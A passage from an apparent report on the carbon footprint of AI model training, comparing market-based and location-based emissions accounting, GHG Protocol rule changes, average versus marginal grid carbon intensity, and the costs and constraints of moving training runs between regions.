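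For such a company, the main question is whether the contract leads to a plant that nobody would otherwise have built, which is called additionality or incrementality. A power purchase agreement signed before construction could plausibly do this, because a wind farm costs a lot to build and banks lend more readily against 15 years of agreed income than against uncertain market prices. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes buyers from outside Alberta's power market who effectively finance renewable projects there.

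A contract to buy clean power is less likely to add new generation where wind and solar farms are already profitable and developers are queuing for grid connections. A wind farm with a Google contract may then take a connection that would have gone to a wind farm with another buyer, so the total amount of clean power stays the same.

If developers would have built half of the wind power contracted for the Iowa run anyway, the contracts avoid about 390 tonnes instead of 775, and the run's emissions are 543 tonnes. The same run at Google's North Carolina site, where the grid averaged 201 g/kWh, would emit 391 tonnes without any contracts. Based on these average grid intensities, the Iowa contracts cut emissions more than moving to North Carolina only if at least 70 percent of the wind power is additional.

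Most of the evidence on whether contracts add new plants comes from computer models of power grids. Supporters of hourly matching cite work by Princeton University's ZERO Lab, the Technical University of Berlin and the International Energy Agency. Some of them add that buying clean power cuts a whole grid's emissions when the power comes from a newly built plant on the buyer's grid and is generated in the same hour the buyer uses electricity. Google's Iowa figure reflects only the hour and the grid, not whether the plants are new.

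### How far the two totals diverge

Companies report both location-based and market-based emissions from their purchased electricity, and the difference shows how much their reported emissions depend on contracts. The Alphabet figures below are for 2025, from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, and the Meta figures are for 2024, from Meta (2025).

| Company and region | Location-based (t) | Market-based (t) | Market-based as a share of location-based |
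| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, all regions | 15,148,700 | 2,815,000 | 19% |
| Alphabet, North America | 11,669,400 | 783,700 | 7% |
| Alphabet, Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1,101,800 | 134,800 | 12% |
| Alphabet, Latin America | 130,600 | 13,900 | 11% |
| Alphabet, Asia Pacific | 2,246,900 | 1,882,600 | 84% |
| Meta, all regions | 5,967,348 | 1,358 | 0.02% |

Alphabet's location-based total is five times its market-based total, and Meta's is more than 4,000 times its market-based total. For the year to June 2024, Microsoft's location-based total was about 10 million tonnes and its market-based total was about 0.26 million. The table leaves out Amazon because it has no comparable location-based total. Amazon also matched its global energy use with clean power, but its emissions still rose (Holder, 2026, *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*).

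Emissions from Google's electricity were two and a half times Meta's when calculated from the local grids, and about 2,000 times Meta's when calculated from the companies' power contracts. Most of the contract-based gap reflects how the two companies buy and count clean power, so Meta's near-zero total does not mean that its data centres run on cleaner grids than Google's.

Alphabet reports that it obtained renewable electricity equal to 100 percent of its use in 2025, but that is an annual, worldwide percentage. Its regional figures are more useful to someone choosing a site. Asia Pacific accounts for 15 percent of its location-based emissions but 67 percent of its market-based ones, because its contracts there cover so little of its electricity use. Location therefore still matters to a developer who wants to cut emissions with contracts, since Iowa has plenty of wind power to buy and much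 of Asia doesn't.

The market-based totals are also less exact than they look, because outside Europe nobody publishes comprehensive figures for the power left on a grid after some customers have claimed its clean power. Two customers can therefore count the same clean megawatt-hour, one through a certificate and the other through the grid average. Alphabet says its own total may include such double counting.

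Critics often describe the gap as concealment. Tech.co's *Big Tech Accused of Greenwashing Over Data Center Emissions* reports a Guardian analysis in which emissions from data centres owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple in 2020–2022 were about 7.6 times what the companies reported. Computer Weekly quotes a similar complaint from a campaign group in 2025, when Google announced a 12 percent fall in data-centre emissions on the market-based measure. The accusation is fair when a company advertises only the smaller total, but too strong when it publishes both, as Alphabet and Meta do.

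The NewClimate Institute (2026), a research group, found that big technology companies also commonly use market-based figures for the electricity that their suppliers use, for instance to make chips. This practice is harder to defend because current rules require location-based figures for suppliers' electricity.

Total emissions rose at all four companies over roughly the first five years of their climate commitments, by nearly 50 percent at Google, 33 percent at Amazon, more than 23 percent at Microsoft and more than 60 percent at Meta, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). These totals include emissions from construction and equipment, which contracts for the companies' own electricity don't affect. The companies' record purchases of clean energy in 2024 and 2025 may have slowed the increase, but they didn't stop it.

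### The dispute over the accounting rules

Most companies follow rules written by the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which is run by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Its 2015 guidance on emissions from purchased energy, known as scope 2, requires companies to report both totals. In October 2025 the Protocol proposed two changes to the market-based method. Large organisations would have to match their contracts with their electricity use hour by hour, and the clean power would have to come from plants that could plausibly deliver it to them. The German data centre with the Spanish solar certificates would meet neither requirement.

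GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes a proposal with several concessions to companies: most organisations would be exempt from hourly matching, users without hourly meters could apply a standard daily pattern, and existing long-term contracts could keep their status. The proposal did not require the plants supplying the power to be new.

The consultation ran until the end of January 2026. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) gives the ratings for hourly matching by type of respondent:

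| Respondents | Number | Support | Little or no support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 82% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 81 | 26% | 62% |
| Universities and researchers | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Non-profit organisations | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |
| All, including smaller groups | 909 | 22% | 70% |

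The 70 percent is a poor guide to expert opinion because the respondents chose to take part and nearly half were companies that might have to pay for the change. The software firms also have an interest, since many would sell the tracking tools.

Opponents mostly object to the cost and the effect on the market. Of those who rated the proposal low, 87 percent worried that it could discourage companies from buying clean power at all, and 84 percent wanted hourly matching to be optional. Randi Morrison (2026) reports in *Coalition Aligns with Society Position on Scope 2 GHG Emissions* that a coalition of 66 organisations also asked in May for hourly matching to be optional. Among supporters, 96 percent agreed that hourly matching would better reflect how grids operate and would end claims such as using solar power at night. The Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, published an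 open letter whose signatories accept that companies would find it harder to claim zero emissions and call this "a strength rather than a defect".

Google and Microsoft favour hourly matching, while Amazon and Meta want a method that credits companies for the emissions their purchases avoid, according to Trellis' *Climate goals at Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft*. The Irish Times' *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech's bid to rewrite the rules* (2024), a Financial Times investigation, found that Amazon, Meta and Google had funded and lobbied the Protocol and paid for research that supported their positions.

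In July 2026, a large majority of the Protocol's standards board backed developing two separate market-based measures to satisfy both camps, in an informal poll (GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026). One would follow the view that purchases cut emissions when they match the buyer's use in time and place and pay for new plants. The other would keep annual matching with loose geographic limits, so that more companies take part. The board has not decided whether companies must report both. If they must, the Iowa run could have high reported emissions under one measure and zero under the other.

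The 2015 rules still apply in December 2026. The Protocol is merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization, and now plans a joint consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026).

Other bodies are moving faster. The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour, as Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*. In June, the non-profit Climate Group launched a coalition of businesses for round-the-clock clean power, with AstraZeneca and Unilever among those involved (BusinessGreen, *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition*, 2026).

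### Power plants at the data centre

A company can also generate power at the data centre, or buy directly from a plant next door. The site's emissions can then be much higher or lower than an estimate based on the grid average.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, trains them in Memphis, Tennessee. The regional utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, gets about half its electricity from reactors and dams, and its average is roughly 300 g/kWh. To get power sooner than the grid could provide it, xAI installed gas turbines at the site, and in July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15 of them, with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts.

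Small turbines like these turn about 36 percent of the fuel's heat into electricity, so they emit about 560 g/kWh, nearly twice the grid average. Olmo 3's final runs would emit about 1,080 tonnes on the turbines and 580 on the grid. A calculator that looks up the region's carbon intensity would give about 580 tonnes in both cases.

Leaks of natural gas, which is mostly methane, raise the figure further. A letter to Meta from the US Senate Environment and Public Works Committee cites a Rocky Mountain Institute analysis that found gas to be as bad for the climate as coal at a leak rate of 0.2 percent. That leak rate would add just 12 g/kWh to the Memphis turbines' emissions if a gram of methane counts as 30 grams of carbon dioxide, the usual comparison over 100 years. The institute's result depends on using a shorter period and crediting coal plants for the cooling effect of their sulphur pollution.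 Even on the 100-year comparison, a leak rate of 2 percent would add about 120 g/kWh, which is a significant amount.

Amazon's data centre beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, by contrast, has a low-carbon power supply. In June 2025 the plant's main owner, Talen Energy, agreed to supply Amazon with up to 1,920 megawatts until 2042, about three-quarters of the plant's capacity. At life-cycle emissions of 7 to 12 g/kWh, Olmo 3's final runs would emit between 14 and 23 tonnes at this data centre, less than in Sweden.

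But the Susquehanna reactors have supplied the regional grid since the 1980s. When Amazon takes their output, other customers need replacement power, and if gas plants provide it at 400 g/kWh, total emissions rise by about 780 tonnes. The contract makes the site cleaner but not the grid, and the same is true of a training run that uses hydropower Norway would have exported.

Keeping open a reactor that would otherwise have closed, or building a new one, adds clean power. In January 2026, Meta announced projects to extend the lives of existing nuclear plants and to develop new reactor technology. The extensions add clean power only if the owners would otherwise have shut the plants down, which is less likely now that demand is rising. New reactors would certainly add power, but few developers expect to finish any before the 2030s. Gas plants are available sooner, and Patrick Huang, an analyst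 at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, told the Associated Press that technology companies now have to use whatever power they can get, which is increasingly gas.

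## Whether average or marginal carbon intensity should guide the choice

Advocates and critics of moving training can agree on a run's electricity use but disagree widely about the emissions a move would save, because they multiply that electricity by different carbon intensities. Suppose a 1,947 MWh job, the size of Olmo 3's final runs, moves from a coal-heavy grid that averages 800 g/kWh to a hydropower grid that averages 20. Using average intensity, its emissions fall 40-fold, from 1,558 tonnes to 39. But if coal plants at 900 g/kWh cut their output when the job leaves, and gas plants at 400 g/kWh raise theirs when it arrives, then using marginal intensity, emissions fall by a little over half, from 1,752 tonnes to 779.

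Published ranges are also wider for average intensity than for marginal intensity. Lacoste and colleagues report a 40-fold range using averages, while the marginal figures in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* differ less than 4-fold between regions. The two ranges cover different places, so a fair comparison needs both figures for the same grids from one source.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) publishes such a pair for US grid regions, using 2023 data. Its "non-baseload" rate counts only plants that burn fuel and gives less weight to those that run most of the time, so it roughly approximates marginal intensity. The table applies both rates to the 1,947 MWh job.

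| Grid region | Average (g/kWh) | Non-baseload (g/kWh) | Job, average | Job, non-baseload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midwest (parts of Missouri and Illinois) | 566 | 831 | 1,101 t | 1,617 t |
| Lower Mississippi Valley | 336 | 521 | 655 t | 1,015 t |
| Virginia and the Carolinas | 269 | 587 | 524 t | 1,142 t |

Moving the job from the Midwest to Virginia cuts its emissions by 52 percent using average rates and 29 percent using non-baseload rates. The savings in tonnes are much closer, at 577 and 475, because the non-baseload rate is higher than the average by a similar amount in both regions.

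The choice between Virginia and the lower Mississippi depends more on which measure is used. Virginia's region is cleaner on average because it has many nuclear reactors, but reactors don't increase their output for a new customer. Moving a training run from the lower Mississippi to Virginia saves 131 tonnes by the average figures but adds 127 tonnes by the non-baseload figures.

Marginal figures don't always narrow the gap between regions. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Cote and Sun, 2025) simulates the western US grid. It finds marginal intensities of about 90 g/kWh in the Pacific Northwest and Montana, where hydropower and wind often have output to spare, and about 710 g/kWh in Idaho, Wyoming, Colorado and Utah, where coal plants often meet extra demand. The difference is about eightfold, and moving the job from the second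 region to the first would save about 1,200 tonnes.

Average carbon intensity can't predict where marginal intensity will differ from it. Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals*, compared the two in 65 regions and found very little correlation between them. A schedule that lowered emissions on one measure could raise them on the other.

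### How researchers estimate marginal intensity

The simplest way to estimate marginal intensity is to fit a line to past data on how a region's power plant output and emissions changed from one hour to the next. The slope of the line is the estimate, so if emissions typically rise by 450 tonnes when output rises by 1,000 MWh, the estimated marginal intensity is 450 g/kWh.

Marginal intensity is hard to estimate because output and emissions also change for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a reactor shutting down for repairs. The University of Edinburgh Business School (2025) summarizes a regression that accounts for outages and for limits on how quickly plants can change their output. The regression estimated that marginal intensity was above the average in 22 of 29 European electricity markets.

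A power-system model needs more information but represents cause and effect directly. The researcher enters each plant's cost, output limits and emission rate, and the model finds the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand without overloading any power line. The researcher then adds a little demand, runs the model again and divides the change in total emissions by the change in demand.

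The emissions caused by extra electricity demand depend on where on the grid it is added, because power lines have limited capacity. Engineers call the emissions per unit of extra demand at a single connection point, or node, its locational marginal emission rate. A training run in northern Sweden therefore adds almost no emissions in the hours when the lines south are full and wind farms switch off.

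Locational rates can also fall outside the range of individual plants' emission rates. In Cote and Sun's simulation, Idaho's summer average was higher than a coal plant's emission rate, because extra demand there led the grid to use more fossil power and less renewable power. The rate can be negative if extra demand at one node relieves a full transmission line and lets a cleaner plant replace a dirtier one.

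PJM, the largest US grid operator, publishes a marginal emissions rate for every node every five minutes. *One number per hour is not enough* (Shi and Yan, 2026) examines these rates for Ashburn, Virginia, which is in the world's largest concentration of data centres. In January 2025, the rate was in the range typical of gas plants 59 percent of the time, in the range typical of coal plants 21 percent of the time, and zero or negative nearly 5 percent of the time.

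### Short-run and long-run figures

All these methods take the existing power plants as fixed. That is reasonable over a week but wrong over twenty years, because lasting demand changes which plants companies build and close.

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory publishes estimates of both effects. Its short-run marginal rate is the emission rate of the existing plant that would serve a little extra demand. Its long-run rate covers the mix of generation that the demand would bring about, including new plants and those that stay open because of it. *Cambium 2024 Scenario Descriptions and Documentation* (Gagnon, Sanchez Perez and colleagues, 2025) explains how two models produce the estimates. One chooses which plants and power lines to build or retire across 133 areas at the lowest total cost, and the other simulates how the resulting system runs in each hour of the year. The researchers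 calculate the long-run rate by raising demand in all hours, which suits AI chips that run day and night.

They suggest using the long-run rate from the start for demand that grid planners expected. For unexpected demand, they suggest the short-run rate for the first several years, until companies have had time to build, and the long-run rate after that. Applied to training, this gives:

| Decision | Suitable marginal figure |
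| --- | --- |
| Where to run a one-week job | Short-run rate for that week |
| Where to run a month-long job | Short-run rate averaged over the month |
| Where to build a permanent one-gigawatt campus | Long-run rate, after some years at the short-run rate if planners didn't expect the campus |

A developer who trains one model after another at the same site is in the position of the campus, however short each run is.

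The difference between short-run and long-run marginal intensity can be very large for a campus. Suppose existing plants would meet its demand at 600 g/kWh, while the plants that companies would eventually build for it would emit 200 g/kWh. A campus drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh. Over 20 years, the short-run figure gives 105 million tonnes and the long-run figure gives 35 million. If the new plants take three years to build, the total is about 46 million.

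Long-run effects can raise emissions. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) models how power plant construction in PJM's area would change if data centres could move or interrupt part of their work. By 2038 this flexibility avoids 44 gigawatts of gas plants and lowers the system's cost by 6 percent. But without a limit on carbon, it raises that year's emissions by 33 percent, because coal plants generate much of the electricity that the avoided gas plants would have supplied. A short-run calculation can't include this effect because it assumes that the same plants exist either way.

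The weakness of long-run rates is that they depend on forecasts of what companies will build. The 2022 edition of Cambium projected rapid growth in renewable power because of new tax credits. Queues for grid connections, a shortage of power lines and local opposition then slowed construction, so Gagnon and colleagues limited the near-term construction projected in the 2024 edition. A campus chosen using the 2022 figures could have much higher emissions than its owner expected.

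### Tests on simulated grids

Researchers mostly test average and marginal carbon intensity on simulated grids, because nobody can run a real grid twice, once with a data centre's work moved and once without. They have simulated data centres move work according to one of the two measures, then recalculate every power plant's output and compare total emissions.

*ElectricityEmissions.jl* (Gorka, Rhodes and Roald, 2024) simulates a year on a standard test grid with 73 nodes and 158 generators. It adds four 250-megawatt data centres that can move work between sites and between hours of the same day.

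| Figure the data centres followed | Change in emissions credited to them | Change in the whole grid's emissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locational marginal | −0.90% | −1.00% |
| Grid average | −3.72% | +0.33% |
| Locational average | −4.14% | −0.02% |

Using average carbon intensity, the data centres could report a fall in emissions of almost 4 percent while the grid emitted more, because the accounting method assigned the difference to other customers. The California grid on 10 June 2021 helps explain why average figures mislead. Its average carbon intensity was lowest in the late afternoon, but it had been discarding renewable power earlier in the day. A data centre that waited for the lowest average would have missed the hours when it could have used that surplus.

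Marginal carbon intensity overestimated the saving. Based on the marginal figures before any work moved, emissions should have fallen by about 330,000 tonnes. The grid's emissions fell by only about 160,000 tonnes, because moving so much work changed which plants were marginal. This was a severe test, since the four sites used nearly a fifth of the grid's electricity.

Cote and Sun tested a much larger grid, with 1,493 nodes and a full year of hourly operation. Eight data centres, in cities from Seattle to Phoenix, could each raise or lower their electricity use by up to 20 percent, as long as their combined daily total stayed the same. With 100-megawatt sites, the reduction in emissions was 92 percent of that predicted from the marginal rates. The figure was 89 percent with 200-megawatt sites, and 86 to 89 percent with only three Californian sites.

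They also ran a test closer to choosing a site, adding a constant 200-megawatt load at a random node in a random hour. Over 1,000 repetitions, total emissions rose by 114 percent of the predicted amount. The tonnages they report for this test work out to about 5 g/kWh, roughly a hundredth of their own marginal rates. This is probably a unit error, which would not affect the percentages.

These percentages show that marginal rates stay fairly accurate when the change in demand is large. They don't show whether the rates are right for the real western grid, because the predictions and the "actual" changes come from the same model. The eight data centres used only 1 to 2 percent of the grid's electricity, which helps explain why the predictions were more accurate than in the smaller test.

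*Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers* (Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and the consultancy Electric Power Engineers, used a more realistic model. It simulated the Texas electricity market with nearly 8,900 nodes, calibrated to records from 2023. One 400-megawatt data centre was in a region rich in wind power and another was in a region that depends on coal and gas. Each could vary its power use between 320 and 480 megawatts. The table gives the yearly cut in the whole grid's emissions when each site shifted its work only in time.

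| What the site followed | Windy region (thousand t) | Coal and gas region (thousand t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible schedule | 65.4 | 36.4 |
| Local electricity price | 20.8 | 6.3 |
| Grid's average carbon intensity | 10.9 | −8.8 |
| WattTime's marginal estimate | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| A daily choice among several signals | 42.9 | 18.9 |

Following average carbon intensity raised emissions in the coal and gas region. In the windy region, the marginal estimate that customers could buy did no better than the average. Marginal rates calculated inside the simulation did better than any other single signal, but a data-centre operator couldn't calculate them because they depend on confidential market data.

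Price was a good guide in Texas because very low prices usually meant that wind farms had spare power. But in Cote and Sun's western grid, low prices drew work towards coal plants in Utah and Colorado and raised total emissions.

Letting work move between the two Texas sites increased the savings, but only when the windy region had unused renewable power. On high-demand days, mostly in summer, coal and gas plants met extra demand in both places, and Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues conclude that moving work might then not reduce emissions further. The same could happen to a training run that moves between two grids where gas plants meet extra demand, even if the grids' average carbon intensities are very different.

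### Objections to marginal figures

Critics of marginal intensity mostly accept that it is the right quantity in principle, but object that nobody can measure it. An operator knows how much each power plant generated in a given hour, but can't observe what the plants would have generated if demand had been slightly lower.

Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, argue that marginal carbon intensity is unsuitable for carbon accounts and scheduling. The estimates come from models that outsiders often can't inspect, and different models can give very different results. They quote WattTime's own statement that "marginal emissions are not directly measurable". Electricity Maps has stopped supplying marginal figures, partly for these reasons.

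Electricity Maps' *Optimizing electricity consumption with a marginal signal* reports large differences between WattTime's figures and those of PJM, the grid operator. In its example from January 2024, WattTime's marginal intensity for PJM was lowest when renewable output was also lowest. This could be correct even though it looks wrong, because coal plants may already have been at full output, leaving gas plants to meet any extra demand. Electricity Maps sells the competing average data, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Still, the disagreement is a problem for developers, who have no simple way to find out which figures are right.

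Wiesner and Kao would replace marginal intensity with a measure of excess power, meaning electricity that the grid generates or could generate but can't use. Unlike a marginal rate, this measure shows how much surplus there is, so a data centre can stay within it and avoid causing a gas plant to start. California already publishes how much wind and solar power it turns away each hour.

Another objection to marginal intensity is that it is high when an inflexible coal plant is producing surplus power, even though using that power would add no emissions. This is a fault in how some providers estimate marginal intensity. The true figure would be zero if the plant burned the same amount of fuel either way. Surplus power would also be of limited use for a long training run, which needs power every hour.

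Shi and Yan raise a different problem. A single marginal rate describes only a small change in demand. They modelled at least 682 fossil-fuelled generating units in PJM's area for every hour of 2025. In one hour on 20 January, the marginal unit burned coal and emitted 960 g/kWh, but it could supply only 47.5 more megawatts. If a data centre increased its use by 100 megawatts, a gas unit at 400 g/kWh would supply the rest, so the increase would average about 660 g/kWh and the marginal rate would overstate its emissions by 45 percent.

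| Increase in demand | Hours in which the marginal rate was wrong by more than 10% |
| --- | --- |
| 50 MW | 7–12% |
| 100 MW | 15–21% |
| 300 MW | 28–50% |
| 1,000 MW | 60–83%, except 42% in July |

The errors were often large. For a one-gigawatt increase in electricity use, the median error was 17 to 33 percent in every month except July. An operator who changes a large data centre's electricity use from hour to hour therefore needs an emissions figure specific to the size and direction of each change.

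The hourly errors matter much less for a long training run, because they largely cancel. Shi and Yan found almost the same monthly emissions per kilowatt-hour for an extra 50 megawatts as for an extra 1,000. They also calculated that if a data centre used an extra 100 megawatts throughout January, much as a month-long training run would, the grid would emit 48,250 more tonnes, but location-based accounting would assign the data centre 25,780. The rest would be assigned to other customers, whose share of the added emissions ranged over the year from 47 percent in January to 59 percent in April.

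Those shares are probably too high because the model leaves out power lines. In January and July, coal was marginal in 45 to 49 percent of the model's hours but in only 21 to 28 percent of PJM's published intervals. At assumed rates of 400 g/kWh for gas, 600 for the intermediate intervals, 900 for coal and zero for the negative intervals, the published data give a marginal average of roughly 520 g/kWh in January and 570 in July. That is still around one and a half times the grid's average of about 350 to 360.

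### Which figure to use for which decision

One advantage of using average intensity to report a company's share of emissions is that everyone's shares add up to the grid's total. Shares based on marginal intensity don't have to match that total, and when Gorka and colleagues tested them on a grid that emitted 15.8 million tonnes, customers' shares came to 33.0 million. Cote and Sun describe an accounting system that does add up, but only by giving clean power plants and some power lines negative emissions.

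*Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) cites Greenhouse Gas Protocol guidance that recommends marginal rates for decisions that change where electricity is used. The Protocol's reporting rules use average rates for a separate purpose, so a developer can follow both. Shi and Yan recommend publishing the two totals together, because a company that reports only the average-based total can lower it by shifting emissions onto other customers.

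When choosing a region for a single run, a developer should use the short-run marginal rate averaged over the expected length of the run, and compare estimates from more than one provider if possible. If only average intensities are available, a small difference between two grids is weak evidence that choosing the lower one would reduce emissions. In the EPA figures, the 67 g/kWh gap between Virginia and the lower Mississippi reversed on the non-baseload measure, while the 297 g/kWh gap between the Midwest and Virginia shrank only slightly. Even a large gap may be misleading if the cleaner grid exports its surplus, as in the earlier hydropower example.

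The long-run marginal rate is the best guide to where to build, when tested under several assumptions about which power plants companies will build. Short-run marginal rates can be a worse guide than averages. Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues cite a long-term modelling study in which short-run rates performed worse than both average and long-run rates because they left out the new renewable plants that extra demand would bring.

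Better data could settle part of the dispute. Grid operators already have the models and confidential bids needed to calculate what a large data centre adds to emissions. Shi and Yan propose that operators publish emissions rates for several sizes of increase and decrease in demand, which would take one extra model run for each size and direction. More regions could also publish how much renewable power they turn away, by location and hour.

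Sudden changes in demand could help researchers check the models against real power plants. On 22 July 2026, a power line fault in Northern Virginia caused data centres to switch about 3.8 gigawatts of demand to their own backup supply. Hourly records of fuel use and emissions exist for most large US fossil-fuelled plants, so researchers could compare which plants reduced their output after such an event with each model's predictions. A short emergency differs from a planned move, and it can't test long-run rates. Testing those would require tracking, over years, which power plants opened and closed in regions that gained large data centres and in similar regions that didn't.

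## What it costs to move a training run, and what limits the choice

A developer may be unable to get chips in the region where training would emit the least carbon, or may have to pay too much for them there. The obstacles depend on whether the developer rents chips or builds a cluster. A customer who rents from a cloud company picks a region for one job and can pick another next month, while a company that builds a training cluster commits billions of dollars to one site for 15 years or more.

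### What a cloud customer pays

Moving the earlier 10 GWh run from a gas-fired grid at 400 g/kWh to a hydropower grid at 20 g/kWh cuts its location-based emissions by 3,800 tonnes. If electricity costs 2 cents more per kilowatt-hour at the clean site, the run costs $200,000 more, or about $53 for each tonne avoided. Allowances under the EU's emissions cap mostly traded between €60 and €85 a tonne in 2025, so $53 is a fair price if total emissions also fall by 3,800 tonnes. If half of the hydropower would otherwise have replaced gas power abroad, total emissions fall by only 2,000 tonnes, and the cost rises to $100 a tonne.

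Cloud customers, however, pay for electricity as part of the hourly rent for chips, and the rent is far larger than the cost of the power. The Olmo 3 team estimated 1.3 kWh per chip-hour for its H100 chips, and at that rate a 10 GWh run takes about 7.7 million chip-hours. In January 2026 Amazon raised its price for reserved time on a machine with eight H200 chips to $41.61 an hour in most regions, or $5.20 per chip. The H200 has the same power rating as the H100, so at that price the run costs about $40 million, and the extra $200,000 for electricity is half a percent of that. Large customers negotiate lower rents, but electricity would still be a small part of the bill.

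Moving one chip-hour from the gas grid to the hydropower grid avoids about half a kilogram of CO2e. At $100 a tonne, that is worth 5 cents, or 1 percent of the chip's hourly rent. A small regional difference in rent therefore outweighs any plausible value of the avoided emissions.

Rent often differs between regions by more than 1 percent. The table gives Amazon's long-standing list prices for a small machine with one T4, an older NVIDIA chip suited to modest training jobs. The carbon figures for Virginia come from the EPA, and those for the other regions come from *Green AI Carbon Optimizer*, the comparison of 100 cloud regions.

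| Region | Price per hour | Compared with Virginia | Grid (g/kWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | $0.526 | – | 269 |
| Stockholm | $0.558 | +6% | 40 |
| Montréal | $0.584 | +11% | 22 |
| Sydney | $0.684 | +30% | 680 |
| Tokyo | $0.710 | +35% | 510 |
| Singapore | $0.736 | +40% | 410 |

A customer in Sydney, Tokyo or Singapore would save money by moving to Stockholm or Montréal. A customer in Virginia would pay more. If the same 6 percent premium applied to an H200, moving from Virginia to Stockholm would cost an extra 31 cents per chip-hour and avoid about a third of a kilogram of emissions, which works out to over $900 a tonne.

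The premium may not exist for newer chips. Amazon charges the same for reserved H200 time in most of the regions that offer it, though northern California cost a fifth more after the January increase. Where rents are equal, moving costs the customer nothing, so it's worth comparing a chip's price across regions before assuming that clean power is expensive.

### Whether the chips are there

Cloud companies install their newest chips in a few regions first. Amazon began renting out NVIDIA's B200 chips in May 2025 in Oregon only, and its first large GB200 systems came online that July in Dallas. A developer who wanted either chip from Amazon that summer had no choice of grid. Using an older, less efficient chip in a cleaner region can cancel part of the emissions savings.

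The size of a run also limits the choice of location. Amazon's reserved blocks cover at most 64 machines, or 512 chips, and a 10 GWh run on 512 chips would take about 21 months. On 10,000 chips it would take a month and draw 13 megawatts. Customers can't order 10,000 connected chips from a price list. They sign a contract months ahead and can usually choose only among the few sites where the provider expects to have that much free capacity. For runs this large, the best time to ask for a low-carbon grid is during contract negotiations.

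### Where the law allows data to go

Most training text has no legal restrictions on where it can be processed, but some data does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts sending personal data out of the European Economic Area unless the destination offers comparable protection or the parties sign approved contracts. Norway and Iceland belong to the area, so a German hospital group could train on patient records in Narvik, Norway, under the same regulation as in Frankfurt. National health laws or the group's own contracts may still require the records to stay in Germany. The EU has also approved transfers of personal data to commercial organisations in Canada.

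US rules mostly restrict data transfers to particular countries. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has limited transfers of bulk health, genetic, financial and location data to China, Russia and a few other countries, none of which is an obvious choice for clean power. Defence work and some state health contracts must stay in the United States, but the customer can still choose between states such as Oregon and Virginia.

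Export controls can also stop the chips from moving. A US rule published in January 2025 would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, with exemptions for 18 allies, including Norway, Sweden, Finland, France and Canada but not Iceland. The government withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but a builder choosing a site for 15 years has to consider that a similar rule could return.

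### What it costs to send the data

Moving a job also means moving its data, which uses electricity in network equipment along the whole route. Guo, Su and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of the network in cutting carbon for geo-shifted workloads*, worked out when the emissions from the transfer cancel the benefit of a cleaner grid. They mapped the cables and routers between cloud regions, estimated each device's electricity use and multiplied it by the carbon intensity of its local grid.

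Their first example is a hypothetical job in Virginia that needs 10 core-hours on ordinary processors but has 500 GB of input and output data. The computing emits 20 grams in Virginia and 5 grams in Amazon's north-western US region, where the grid was a quarter as carbon-intensive at that moment. Sending the data emits about 100 grams, so moving the job raises total emissions more than fivefold.

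With ten times as much computing and the same data, the job emits about 200 grams if it stays in Virginia. In Sweden, which had the cleanest grid, computing emits 10 grams and the transfer 170, so moving there saves only a tenth. Moving to the north-western region saves more because the data travels less far. Guo and colleagues report a total of 125 grams for that region, but their own inputs give 50 grams for the computing instead of 25, which would make the total 150.

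How much data transfer adds to a job's emissions depends on the amount of data moved per unit of computing energy. Guo and colleagues profiled several real jobs. Their job sizes and their assumption of 5 watts per processor core imply about 26,000 gigabits per kilowatt-hour for resizing video and 500 for compiling software. The ratios printed in their paper are about 80 times lower and don't fit those inputs. They estimate that the transfer adds less than 10 percent to the emissions of the compiling job and can cancel the emissions saved by moving the video job.

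A large language model's training run is much better suited to moving than even the compiling job. FineWeb, a public collection of web text with about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), takes up 44 TB. At the rate Guo and colleagues give for Virginia to Sweden, sending all of it would emit about 15 kg. Olmo 3's final runs emitted 647 tonnes in Texas, more than 40,000 times as much. There are only about 0.2 gigabits of data to move per kilowatt-hour of training energy, so the conclusion holds even if the paper's printed ratios are correct.

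The transfer estimate is probably too high as well, because Guo and colleagues used power figures more than ten years old for network devices. In *Carbon-Aware Temporal Data Transfer Scheduling Across Cloud Datacenters*, Rodrigues, Goldverg and Kosar (2025) found that sending data at cleaner hours can cut a transfer's emissions by up to 66 percent compared with the worst schedule and up to 15 percent compared with other schedulers. A 66 percent cut would save about 10 kg when moving a text corpus. They also suggest that changing when machine-learning training runs helps more than changing where it runs, because it can be delayed. Dodge and colleagues found the opposite in their tests of long runs.

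Moving the text corpus also costs little, around $900 at the roughly 2 cents per gigabyte that Amazon charges to send data from Virginia to another region. Moving a 10-petabyte video collection would cost $200,000, as much as the electricity premium in the 10 GWh example, and sending it to Sweden would emit about 3 tonnes. The transfer would take two and a half years over the 1-gigabit connection that Guo and colleagues assume, or nine days at 100 gigabits.

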